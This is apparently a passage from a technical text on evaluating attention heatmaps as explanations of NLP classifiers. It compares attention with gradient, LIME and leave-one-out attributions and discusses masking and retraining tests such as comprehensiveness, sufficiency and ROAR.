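The model would give a probability of 0.50 if all vectors were zero. The integrated gradients add up to −0.34, which is 0.16 minus 0.50. Gradient times input adds up to only −0.22, because the probability changes more slowly near 0.16 than near 0.50. The shortfall is larger for predictions closer to 0 or 1.

If the value vector of "dull" were (0, 0), the plain gradient would still rank the word first, because the output would still respond strongly to a change there. The other two scores would be 0. The plain gradient measures how much a change to the word would affect the output, while the other two scores estimate how much the word contributed to it. People who read a heatmap as showing which words led to a prediction usually have contribution in mind.

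The measure Jain and Wallace called a gradient is closer to gradient times input. They represented each word as a vector of zeros with a single 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary, and took the absolute value of the derivative of the model's output with respect to that 1. By the chain rule, this equals |xₜ · gₜ|, where xₜ is the word's embedding and gₜ is the gradient of the output with respect to xₜ.

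### Signed or absolute scores

Attention weights can't be negative, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Gradient times input and integrated gradients give signed scores that do, so the validator has to decide whether to rank words by those scores or by their absolute values.

Using signed rather than absolute gradient scores can reverse the result. Attention weights rank the words in "a dull film" in the order dull, film, a. The absolute value of gradient times input gives the same order, so Kendall's τ is 1. Signed scores for the positive class give the order film, a, dull, and τ is −0.33. For the negative class, the signs flip and the order becomes dull, a, film, so τ is 0.33. Absolute scores are the fairer comparison because attention could not match a signed ranking even if it identified every influential word. But a high correlation with absolute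 scores does not support reading dark shading in an attention heatmap as evidence for the predicted class.

### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the scores explain. Common baselines for text are zero vectors and the padding token, which software uses to fill short texts to a fixed length.

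Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary language models, which predict the next token, never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The output on a baseline of zeros or padding may therefore be arbitrary, and so may the attribution scores. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in text in which [MASK] replaced a varying share of the tokens. For this model, [MASK] means that the token in that position is unknown, so they use the [MASK] vector as the baseline.

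[MASK] is a better-founded starting point, but only the two ends of the path from [MASK] to the real token are states the model was trained on. Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as made of such states, but the vectors halfway between [MASK] and "dull" belong to no token, and training on tokens alone doesn't teach the model how to process them.

A validator can at least check what the model predicts on the baseline. In *Reading Why* (2026), Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak trained several small models on the SNLI task (follows, contradicts or neither). When they switched off every word, their ordinary transformer answered "neither" with a probability between 0.78 and 0.98. Integrated gradients explains how the model's output changes from the baseline, so there is little to explain when its answer on the full text is also "neither". The ranking did not suffer much in this case, since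 deleting the top-ranked word changed the model's answer about as often for those texts (33%) as for the others (31%).

The number of points on the path is easier to check, because the scores should add up to the difference in output. On 200 sentence pairs, the median error in that sum was 10% of the difference with 256 points and nearly zero with 4,096. 94% of the top three words were the same with both settings. Using too few points can therefore make the sum inaccurate without changing the ranking much.

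### Gradients through the attention computation

A change to a word's vector affects the output by changing both the content that the attention layer passes on and the attention weights themselves. Jain and Wallace excluded the effect through the weights by treating them as constants when they computed gradients. They argued that this answers a natural question about a heatmap, which is how much the output would change if the word changed slightly but the attention it received stayed as the heatmap shows.

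The blocked route, through the attention scores, can affect the prediction more than the route through the value vectors. In "a dull film", raising the first entry of the value vector of "film" by 0.1 raises the raw score by 0.024. Raising its attention score by 0.1, from 1 to 1.1, raises the raw score by 0.065, because this shifts weight from "dull" to "film". Replacing a word in a real text can change the prediction through both routes. To test whether the prediction depended on the word, a validator should therefore let gradients pass through the attention computation. Blocking them suits the narrower question of what each word contributed given these weights.

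Blocking also favors agreement, because without mixing each token's gradient has its attention weight as a factor.

### The whole ranking or only the top

Kendall's τ over the whole text depends mostly on words that a reader of the heatmap would ignore. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows six heatmaps of one film review that look much alike, and five of them highlight the word "technically", but the average τ between the six rankings is 0.01.

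The same problem arises in current language models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the measured effects of editing tokens in two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests that most tokens have scores near zero, so noise determines their order.

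An alternative to Kendall's τ is to count how many of the top *k* tokens two methods share. This is closer to how people read heatmaps, but the result depends on *k* and on text length. Two random rankings of a 19-token sentence share 26% of their top five tokens on average, compared with 3% for a 179-token review. A validator should fix *k* beforehand and report both τ and the overlap expected by chance.

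### Jain and Wallace's results

Jain and Wallace computed τ between attention weights and their gradient measure for every test text in their datasets. They did this for a bidirectional LSTM and for a simpler encoder that processes each word independently of the others. They also compared attention weights with leave-one-out scores, where a word's score is the total variation distance between the predictions with and without it. The ranges in the table cover the different predicted classes.

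| Task | Tokens per text | Gradient, LSTM | Share of texts significant | Gradient, no mixing | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 | 0.31–0.33 | 36–38% | 0.57–0.59 | 0.16–0.36 |
| SST | 19 | 0.34–0.36 | 48–49% | 0.60–0.61 | 0.27–0.32 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.36–0.42 | 82–90% | 0.76–0.78 | 0.30–0.43 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.07–0.21 | 37–61% | 0.75–0.79 | 0.06–0.20 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.43–0.44 | 100% | 0.67–0.68 | 0.34 |
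| CNN questions | 761 | 0.24 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.40–0.42 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.41–0.45 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.46–0.47 | 100% | 0.77 | 0.46–0.47 |

With the LSTM, attention agrees only moderately with either measure. The lowest value in the study was −0.02, on an artificial task that requires combining two facts from a short story. Jain and Wallace considered this a problem for using attention as an explanation, because the effect of changing or removing a word has an obvious meaning and attention does not match it closely.

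The share of significant correlations is a poor measure of their strength. A correlation is significant if two unrelated rankings would rarely produce a τ that large by chance, and chance correlations get smaller as texts get longer. For *n* tokens, their standard deviation is √(2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))). At the usual 5% level, τ has to exceed about 0.33 for a text of 19 tokens, 0.10 for 179 tokens and 0.03 for 1,858. The mean τ on SST is close to its threshold, so only about half of the texts pass. Nearly all the CNN texts pass, even though their correlations are much weaker. A significant correlation between attention and gradients on long documents is therefore very weak evidence that the two agree closely.

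Attention weights correlate much more strongly with gradients when the encoder does not mix tokens than when it does, and their correlation with leave-one-out scores is about 0.375 higher on average. This suggests that a low correlation (τ) largely reflects mixing, which makes the word labels under the heatmap unreliable.

But without mixing, some of the agreement behind the high correlations follows from the model's structure, whether or not attention has picked out the words that matter. The raw score is then z = Σ αₜcₜ, where αₜ is a token's attention weight and cₜ is the score its vector would get alone. Removing token *t* changes z by αₜ(z − cₜ)/(1 − αₜ). The attention weight is a factor in both this change and the blocked gradient.

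Jain and Wallace considered whether noise among unimportant words might explain the low correlations, and made two arguments against it. The first is that noise should also lower the correlations for the encoder without mixing. This is not very convincing, since the shared factor αₜ ties the two rankings together even among unimportant words. The second, better argument is that noise should equally lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, but with the LSTM that correlation is on average 0.2 to 0.25 higher than attention's correlation with either. The only exception was SNLI.

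They also acknowledged that neither measure is ground truth and that no one can say objectively how high the correlation ought to be.

### What attention leaves out even without mixing

Mixing is not the only reason for attention and gradients to differ. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the gradient exactly for a small transformer classifier. The model has a single attention layer with several heads. A linear layer turns each head's output into a score, and the prediction is the average of these scores. No encoder mixes the words beforehand, and there are no residual or feed-forward layers. For a model with one head, the gradient with respect to token *t* is

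gₜ = αₜ · [A + ((cₜ − z)/√d) · B],

where d is the number of entries in each key. A and B are vectors that depend on the model's parameters and on the query but are the same for every token. The first term describes the route through the token's content and the second the route through its attention weight. With several heads, the gradient is the average of such expressions.

Attention and gradients are often correlated because αₜ multiplies the whole formula. But the second term is large for tokens whose content differs from the weighted average, and the attention weight contains no information about that difference. A and B can also make a token's score negative, whereas its attention weight is always positive.

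Blocking the gradient's path through the attention weights removes the second term. A plain gradient score then correlates perfectly with attention in any one-head model of this kind, trained or untrained.

Lopardo and colleagues did the same for LIME, a method that removes random sets of words from a text, records the predictions, and fits a linear model to them. For long texts with no repeated words, LIME's score for a token in a one-head model is approximately

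3/2 · (αₜcₜ − α′ₜc′ₜ),

where α′ₜ and c′ₜ are the attention weight and the score of the "unknown word" token that LIME puts in place of the removed word. If the rest of the model ignores a token's content, cₜ is 0, and its attention weight has no influence on the score, however large it is. The formula also shows how much LIME depends on the replacement. A word that contributes as much as the "unknown word" token gets a score near 0, even if both contribute a lot. In tests, the formula matched LIME's actual output well, including for texts that did repeat words.

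In one example, average attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, while the gradient methods and LIME did not. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive review.

They concluded that gradients and LIME provide more insight than attention weights. The theorems partly support this, because both scores use the content and the classifier's response to it, while attention uses neither. The theorems don't prove that either score ranks words correctly or that attention ranks them wrongly in a given model. They also cover only a single layer, and errors in the approximations could build up over several.

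### Whether agreement is a fair standard

Neely and colleagues objected to judging attention by whether it agrees with other attribution methods. If those methods disagree with each other, then attention's disagreement with one of them is not evidence against attention.

They trained an LSTM classifier and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two film-review tasks and three tasks with pairs of sentences. For each of three random seeds, they explained 500 test texts with five attribution methods and computed τ between all the rankings. The methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP, one based on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input, and SHAP estimates a word's average effect over all combinations of other words. DistilBERT's attention scores came from attention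 rollout. The table gives the lowest and highest mean τ in each group.

| Rankings compared | LSTM, single texts | LSTM, sentence pairs | DistilBERT, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and an attribution method | 0.11–0.25 | 0.01–0.32 | 0.05–0.27 |
| Attribution methods, one built on the other | 0.86–0.97 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.39–0.60 |
| Other pairs of attribution methods | 0.44–0.87 | 0.16–0.50 | 0.00–0.29 |

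The objection holds for DistilBERT. Unrelated attribution methods agree with each other no more than they agree with attention. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which are supposed to estimate the same quantity, have an agreement of at most 0.18. A researcher who used any one method as the standard would have to reject most of the others along with attention.

The same data support the opposite conclusion for the LSTM on single texts, which is close to the setting where Jain and Wallace made most of their case. There, the five methods agree with each other fairly well, and attention is the outlier. Neely and colleagues mention these stronger correlations but treat them as exceptions. Agreement among methods that share a mathematical basis is weak evidence that they are right. But LIME, which computes no gradients, still had a correlation of 0.65 with integrated gradients on IMDB, compared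 with 0.22 for attention.

Sarpong and Commey argue that when attribution methods disagree, the question of which one is correct usually has no answer, because each method defines importance through its own choice of baseline, path or way of removing a word. They recommend tracing the disagreement to these differences. For example, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are closely related in simple networks, but attention layers and residual connections break the relationship. DistilBERT has both in every layer, which may help explain why τ between the two methods on SST was 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

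Neely and colleagues also argued that there may be no single ideal ranking. When two words make a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which word should rank first. This is a good reason not to expect a τ of 1, but it doesn't explain values near 0, which also require the rankings to disagree about which words are irrelevant.

Unlike the other standards, leave-one-out measures the effect of an actual change to the input. It is by definition the right standard for testing whether removing the word with the highest attention weight would change the prediction, and disagreements between other methods don't matter for that test. The objection that the methods disagree therefore applies mainly to researchers who use gradients or LIME to estimate an effect they have not measured.

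### Agreement with people

Neely and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using agreement between methods as a test. They suggested trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit human intuition, perhaps alongside other diagnostic tests. However, these judgments measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

Tongloy and colleagues' experiment shows that such agreement can mean little. They used e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each label. For 1,000 sentence pairs, they ranked the words by several methods and counted how many of the top *k* the annotators had highlighted, where *k* was the number of highlighted words in that pair. They also deleted each method's top-ranked word and checked whether the model's answer changed. The table shows results for their ordinary transformer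 and for some rules that don't use the model.

| Ranking | Top words that annotators highlighted | Answers changed by deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 54% | 34% |
| Gradient times input | 40% | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | 47% | 31% |
| Leave-one-out | 50% | 55% |
| Last token first | 59% | 6–8% |
| Rarest content word of the second sentence first | 58% | 21–24% |
| Random order | 35% | 5–6% |

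Ranking the tokens by position alone, from last to first, matched the annotators better than attention did. The annotators mostly marked rare words late in the second sentence, so any ranking that favors such words scores well. Yet deleting the last token rarely changed the model's answer. A researcher who reports that attention agrees with human highlights should compare it with simple rules like this one, because a random order is too easy to beat.

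The results also strengthen the case against using gradients as a universal standard. In this transformer, deleting the word that attention ranked first changed the answer more than twice as often as deleting the top word by gradient times input. Deleting the five words that gradient times input ranked *lowest* changed the answer in 29% of pairs, compared with about 20% for five random words. Disagreement with gradient times input would therefore count in attention's favor here. In another of the tested models, which replaces softmax attention with squared dot products, gradient times input did better. Deleting its top word changed the answer in 43% of pairs, compared with 31% for attention's top word. The better guide depends on the model, so a validator has to compare the two on the model at hand.

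### What high and low correlations support

A high correlation shows that attention and the gradient score rank the words of these texts in a similar order. The correlation supports the claim that the prediction depended on the top words only if the gradient score predicts what happens when those words change. The validator should also check that the agreement isn't just a result of the architecture, for example by repeating the comparison on an untrained copy of the model. If the correlation is nearly as high there, the agreement doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

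A low correlation shows that the attention and gradient rankings differ, but the correlation alone doesn't show why. The encoder may have mixed information from different words, or the value vectors may differ in ways that the attention weights don't reflect. The gradients may also poorly predict the effect of a change as large as removing a word, or the two methods may agree on the important words and differ only on the rest.

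Leave-one-out scores for a few hundred texts can often distinguish these cases. If gradients track the leave-one-out effects and attention does not, as with Jain and Wallace's LSTM, that is good evidence against reading the heatmap as a ranking of words by influence. If attention tracks them better, the gradients were the wrong standard. If neither does, the low correlation is not evidence about attention in particular. However, when either of two phrases would be enough for the prediction on its own, leave-one-out scores both near 0, so detecting their influence requires removing several words at once.

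## Masking the tokens that attention ranks highest

A masking test removes several tokens at once, starting with those that an explanation ranks highest, and measures how far the model's accuracy or confidence falls. Because it removes tokens together, it can detect redundant evidence that leave-one-out misses. If the prediction depended on the words with the highest attention weights, removing them should cause a larger drop than removing other words. The result depends heavily on how the tokens are removed and what the drop is compared with.

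### The procedure

For each test text, the validator:

1. ranks the tokens by attention weight;
2. removes the top *k* percent, for example by replacing each with a mask token;
3. runs the model again and records the predicted label and the probability of the class it originally predicted;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 with the same number of tokens chosen at random, with the tokens that have the lowest attention, and with the top tokens by a gradient score;
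5. repeats everything for several values of *k*.

The random ranking shows how large a drop the loss of any text would cause, and the gradient ranking shows that a larger drop was possible than the one from masking by attention. The same steps work for attention weights corrected for their value vectors and, in a long prompt, for whole passages instead of tokens.

The figures in this example are invented. A classifier is tested on 500 texts with 20% of the tokens masked.

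| Tokens masked | Accuracy | Drop beyond random masking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Random | 0.86 | 0 |
| Highest attention | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Highest gradient score | 0.70 | 0.16 |

Masking the tokens that attention ranks highest causes a drop of 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the tokens that gradients rank highest. Any masking causes a drop of 0.04. After subtracting this from both, the drop for attention is half the drop for gradients, rather than 60%.

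With 500 texts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02. The validator should therefore compare the rankings on the same texts and count those the model gets wrong under only one ranking. If the model is wrong only after gradient-ranked masking on 60 texts and only after attention-ranked masking on 20, the difference in accuracy is 40/500 = 0.08, with a standard error of 0.018. With two separate samples of 500 texts, the standard error would be 0.028. Even with the smaller error, "half" is a rough figure. If attention's extra drop of 0.08 is as uncertain as this difference, the true share could be between about 0.3 and 0.7.

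### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and decision flips

Accuracy changes only when a label changes, so many researchers measure confidence instead. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two measures. If *p* is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, *x* is the text and *r* is the set of top-ranked tokens, then

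comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For "a dull film", the comprehensiveness of "dull" is 0.57, the same as its leave-one-out effect. Keeping only "dull" raises the probability of the negative class from 0.84 to 0.95, so the sufficiency is −0.11. The direction of the sufficiency score varies between papers. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sign and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, so a higher value is better in that paper.

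Both measures require choosing how many tokens to put in *r*. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average number that human annotators had highlighted in the dataset or averaged the scores from using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

A third measure avoids this choice. The validator removes tokens from the top of the ranking until the label changes, and records the share removed. A smaller share is better. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the explanations that do best on this measure can do worst on sufficiency. This can happen because removing the word "not" may flip a decision at once, even though "not" on its own supports no decision.

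DeYoung and colleagues tested attention in a model that passed BERT's vectors through an LSTM and then an attention layer. The table gives comprehensiveness, averaged over the five shares of tokens.

| Ranking | Film reviews | Fact checking | Reading comprehension | Commonsense questions | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.124 | 0.180 |
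| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.223 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, masking the tokens that attention ranked highest produced 85% of the drop that the gradient ranking did, after subtracting the drop from masking random tokens. On the other four tasks, the figure was between 12% and 24%, and attention was barely better than random. LIME did best on every task, but it had an advantage because it computes its scores by removing words, which is almost the same as the test.

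By contrast, attention did slightly better than gradients on sufficiency for every task except e-SNLI, where keeping the top attention tokens preserved the prediction less well than keeping random ones (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). Attention can therefore look better or worse than gradients on the same model, depending on which of the two measures a validator reports.

### Erasing weights at the attention layer

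Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer instead of words from the input. They set the chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the final classifier. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. The method tests whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the layer above. They called this the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet, because it leaves out everything the encoder did beforehand.

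Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, choosing among five or ten classes. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined words into sentence vectors and a second that combined those into a document vector. Serrano and Smith tested only the last layer, so in hierarchical models they erased sentences rather than words.

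They first erased one item per document, either the one with the highest attention weight or another chosen at random. These are the results for hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, as percentages of test documents.

| Dataset | Only the top item flipped the decision | Only the random item did | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
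| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures changed the prediction, it was usually the erasure of the top item. But in most documents neither did, even though a Yahoo question has only about six sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each have been enough to identify the topic. Erasing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, but often only slightly more, even when the two items' attention weights differed by 0.4.

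They then erased items in order until the decision changed, and compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of the two. They took the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each *attention weight*, not each word's vector. This gradient is large for a vector that points strongly to the predicted class, even if the vector has little weight. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The content of the vectors was therefore a better guide to their influence than the weights were. The product order usually needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order.

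Whatever the order of removal, many items often had to be removed before the predicted label changed. For some models, the label of the median document didn't change until nearly every item was gone. The encoder explains much of this, as it did for shuffling. A recurrent encoder can copy evidence from one informative word into the vectors at many positions, so erasing the most attended vectors leaves the same evidence in the others.

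Serrano and Smith checked this by limiting how much context the encoder could mix into each word. Decisions flipped much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its two neighbors on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. In the models without encoders, attention was about as good as gradients or better. The contrast was weaker in the hierarchical models, probably because a sentence and its two neighbors on either side make up much of a six-sentence document.

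A late flip, like robustness to shuffling, is therefore poor evidence that the highlighted *word* did not matter. A validator has to delete the word from the input to remove its information from every vector. Decision flips also suit only some tasks, because translation and text generation have so many possible outputs that almost any change could flip the choice.

### Ways to remove a token

The validator has to replace the words removed from the input with something. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five replacements. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two tasks, SNLI and SST, used each method to replace a random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens, and measured accuracy. Because every method replaced the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy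 to how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the model.

| Method | What the model receives for "a dull film" | Main problem | Result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention | The full text, but no position can attend to "dull" | Works only in transformers | One of the two best |
| [MASK] | "a [MASK] film" | Unfamiliar to models not trained with it | One of the two best |
| Deletion | "a film" | Shifts later words and can create a normal sentence with another meaning | Up to 4.7 points below blocked attention |
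| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the vector for "dull" | No real token has this vector | Up to 10.5 points below [MASK] |
| Likely substitutes | "a long film", "a new film" and so on, with the predictions combined | Slow, and the new words bring evidence of their own | Often more than 10 points below the best |
| Unknown-word token | "a", the unknown-word token, "film" | Stands for rare words, not missing ones | Not tested |

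The unknown-word token is a common replacement for masked words in LSTM classifiers, whose vocabularies leave out rare words. These models learn what the token usually stands for, which may be names or misspellings, so it can be evidence about the label. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the unknown-word token almost never appears in its training and has little advantage over [MASK].

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of familiarity because it also depends on how much information a method leaves in the input. Blocked attention and [MASK], unlike deletion, keep the remaining words in their original positions. Still, Hase and colleagues sensibly advise using blocked attention or [MASK] with an ordinary BERT-type classifier. With an LSTM, a validator could run the test with both deletion and the unknown-word token to see whether the ranking of methods changes.

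### Masked text that is unlike the training data

Even the best replacement produces texts unlike those the model was trained on, so its accuracy may fall because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of which words are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be in images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, the accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

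Hase and colleagues object to part of this argument. For a particular trained model, they say, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the drop. Their concern is what determines the new prediction. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always produces the same input, a lone [MASK], which never appeared in the training data. The model's prediction for that input depends on the random starting weights and the training settings rather than anything learned about sentiment, and so does every importance score that uses it.

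This makes masking scores unreliable for comparing models. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can get very different scores, because they respond differently to texts with most of the tokens missing. The response may also differ by class. If a toxicity classifier labels a nearly empty comment harmless, masking can change its toxic predictions but rarely its harmless ones. For this reason, Serrano and Smith excluded documents whose predicted label stayed the same even after every item was removed.

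A validator can check for the problem with little computation by running the model on a fully masked text and reporting the results for each predicted class separately. Comparing with the random ranking also helps, since randomly masked texts are strange too. It does not remove the problem, because two rankings may leave texts that are strange to different degrees.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to train a new model on data with the same tokens or pixels removed. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

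1. train a model and compute its explanation for every training and test example;
2. remove the top *t* percent of features from each example;
3. train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set;
4. repeat for several values of *t*, for random removal, and for several training runs.

If removing the features an explanation ranks highest lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, the top-ranked features probably carried information about the label. In Hooker and colleagues' image experiments, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random.

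If masking the top-ranked tokens lowers accuracy no more than masking random ones, the result is ambiguous, because the data may contain redundant evidence. For the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful explanation might highlight only "great". With "great" masked, the retrained model can learn to use "liked", and accuracy stays high. Redundancy also weakens tests without retraining, but the problem is worse with retraining because the new model can use evidence that the original ignored.

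Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, addressed this with a recursive form of ROAR. They masked the top 10% of tokens, retrained the model, recomputed the explanation from the retrained model, masked the next 10%, and so on. Once the model has switched to "liked", a faithful explanation will highlight "liked", and the next round will mask it. In an artificial problem with sixteen features, four of them informative and interchangeable, the recursive test matched the known correct result, while ordinary ROAR did not.

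They gave each experiment a single score, the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve divided by the area between the random curve and the performance on fully masked text. A score of 100% means performance drops immediately to the fully masked level, 0% means the explanation does no better than random, and a negative score means it does worse. They used the LSTM models and datasets from Jain and Wallace's study, with five training seeds.

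| Task | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Questions needing one fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| Questions needing two facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
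| Questions needing three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention had the highest score on five of the eight tasks and was clearly beaten only on SST. This is the best result for attention in any of the masking studies, and it comes from the same kind of model that produced Jain and Wallace's low correlations. The two findings are compatible, because rankings that disagree overall can still both put useful words near the top. On the questions that need two facts, where Jain and Wallace found their lowest correlation, both attention and the gradient scores did well. Most of the performance loss came from masking the first 10% or 20% of tokens.

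The scores also varied with the model. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9 with the LSTM and 56.7 with RoBERTa. Madsen, Meade and colleagues concluded that no explanation method can be recommended in general and that each has to be tested on the task and model it will be used for. They did not test attention in RoBERTa because there is no agreed way to combine the weights from its many heads into one score per token.

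Retraining at ten masking levels with five seeds takes about 50 training runs per explanation method, which is manageable for an LSTM but not for a large language model. A more basic problem is that the test measures the retrained models rather than the one whose heatmap is in question. Madsen, Meade and colleagues say that their test evaluates an architecture, not a particular trained model.

The masks can also leak the correct label. If an explanation of the negative class causes "bad" to be masked only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review, and the retrained model can learn to use it. Leakage makes an explanation look less faithful than it is. It probably affects the gradient scores more, because the study computed them for the correct label, whereas attention weights don't depend on the label. Leakage may therefore account for some of attention's lead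 in the table.

A deeper objection is that a good score, as with the simple network guided by attention weights, shows that the words were informative about the label, not that the original model used them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. An input consists of two random bits, and the label is the first bit. One model's explanation highlights the first bit and another's highlights the second. Replacing both explanations with one that always highlights the first bit improves the ROAR score, because the only bit that determines the label is then always removed. But the new explanation contains no information about which model it came from.

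The same effect appeared in real images. Blurring an explanation cannot add information about the model, yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. Masking with a blurred map removes solid patches, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels does. When half of each bird photograph was removed at random, the retrained model's accuracy was 71% if the removed pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a block.

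These experiments did not cover text, but a similar problem could arise there. A ranking that removes whole phrases may score better than one that removes scattered words, and a fixed list of sentiment words may score better than either. A validator who uses ROAR should include as controls both such a list and the attention map averaged over neighboring words. If these controls score as well as the original map, the map's score is not evidence about the model.

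### Training the model on masked text

Another remedy is to include masked text in the model's training data. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with tokens removed at random, leaving 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them. Test accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of what replaced the removed tokens made almost no difference any more.

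The training also changed how the explanation methods scored. With ordinary BERT models on SNLI, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered confidence by 82 points on average, compared with 34 points for integrated gradients. With the models trained on masked text, the drops were 75 and 43, so LIME's lead shrank from 48 points to 32. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, both drops became smaller. Hase and colleagues point out that a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme with inputs it was never trained on, so higher scores on an ordinary model are no reason to prefer that model.

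In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half the texts in each training batch intact and masked tokens in the other half, using a random rate between 0% and 100% for each text. After training, they masked the highest-ranked tokens step by step and recomputed the ranking each time, as in recursive ROAR but with a single model.

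They also checked whether the masked texts resembled those the model was trained on. Training masks tokens at random, while the test masks them according to a ranking, so the resulting texts could differ considerably. The check compares the model's internal vectors for the test texts with its vectors for randomly masked validation texts. A low *p*-value indicates a mismatch, but a high one does not rule one out.

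On 16 datasets, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found that explanations computed by masking words were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones. The test can be used to validate a heatmap for one specific model, and even for one text. But the developer has to train the model this way. Applying the procedure to a finished classifier produces a different classifier, which may have learned to rely on more words because any of them might be missing.

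### Words that matter only together

Masking tests assume that removing more of the important words lowers the probability of the model's original prediction further. This can fail when one word changes the effect of another. Suppose a model gives the review "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative, which falls to 0.1 without "not" and to 0.5 without either word. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability after removal, is then 0.8 for "not" alone but only 0.4 for both words. An attention map that correctly highlights both words therefore scores lower than one that highlights only "not".

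The obvious remedy is to test sets of words instead of a ranking of single words, but a sentence of 20 tokens has over a million possible subsets. Hase and colleagues could check every subset only for very short texts, typically ten tokens or fewer. For the others, they used a search that starts from a random set, changes it, and keeps the change if the score improves. For each text, they ran ten such searches, limited to about 1,000 runs of the model in total.

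On BoolQ, with models trained on masked text, removing the sets of words the search found lowered confidence by 48 points, compared with 36 for LIME's top words and 12 for those of integrated gradients. On sufficiency, random search, which tries many random sets and keeps the best one, beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. The result of such a search is a better comparison for an attention map than a gradient ranking is, because it shows how large a drop was possible with the same number of words. Searching takes too much computation for a large test set, but a few hundred texts would usually be enough. The sets it finds should not be judged by the score they were chosen to maximize.

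### Different amounts removed

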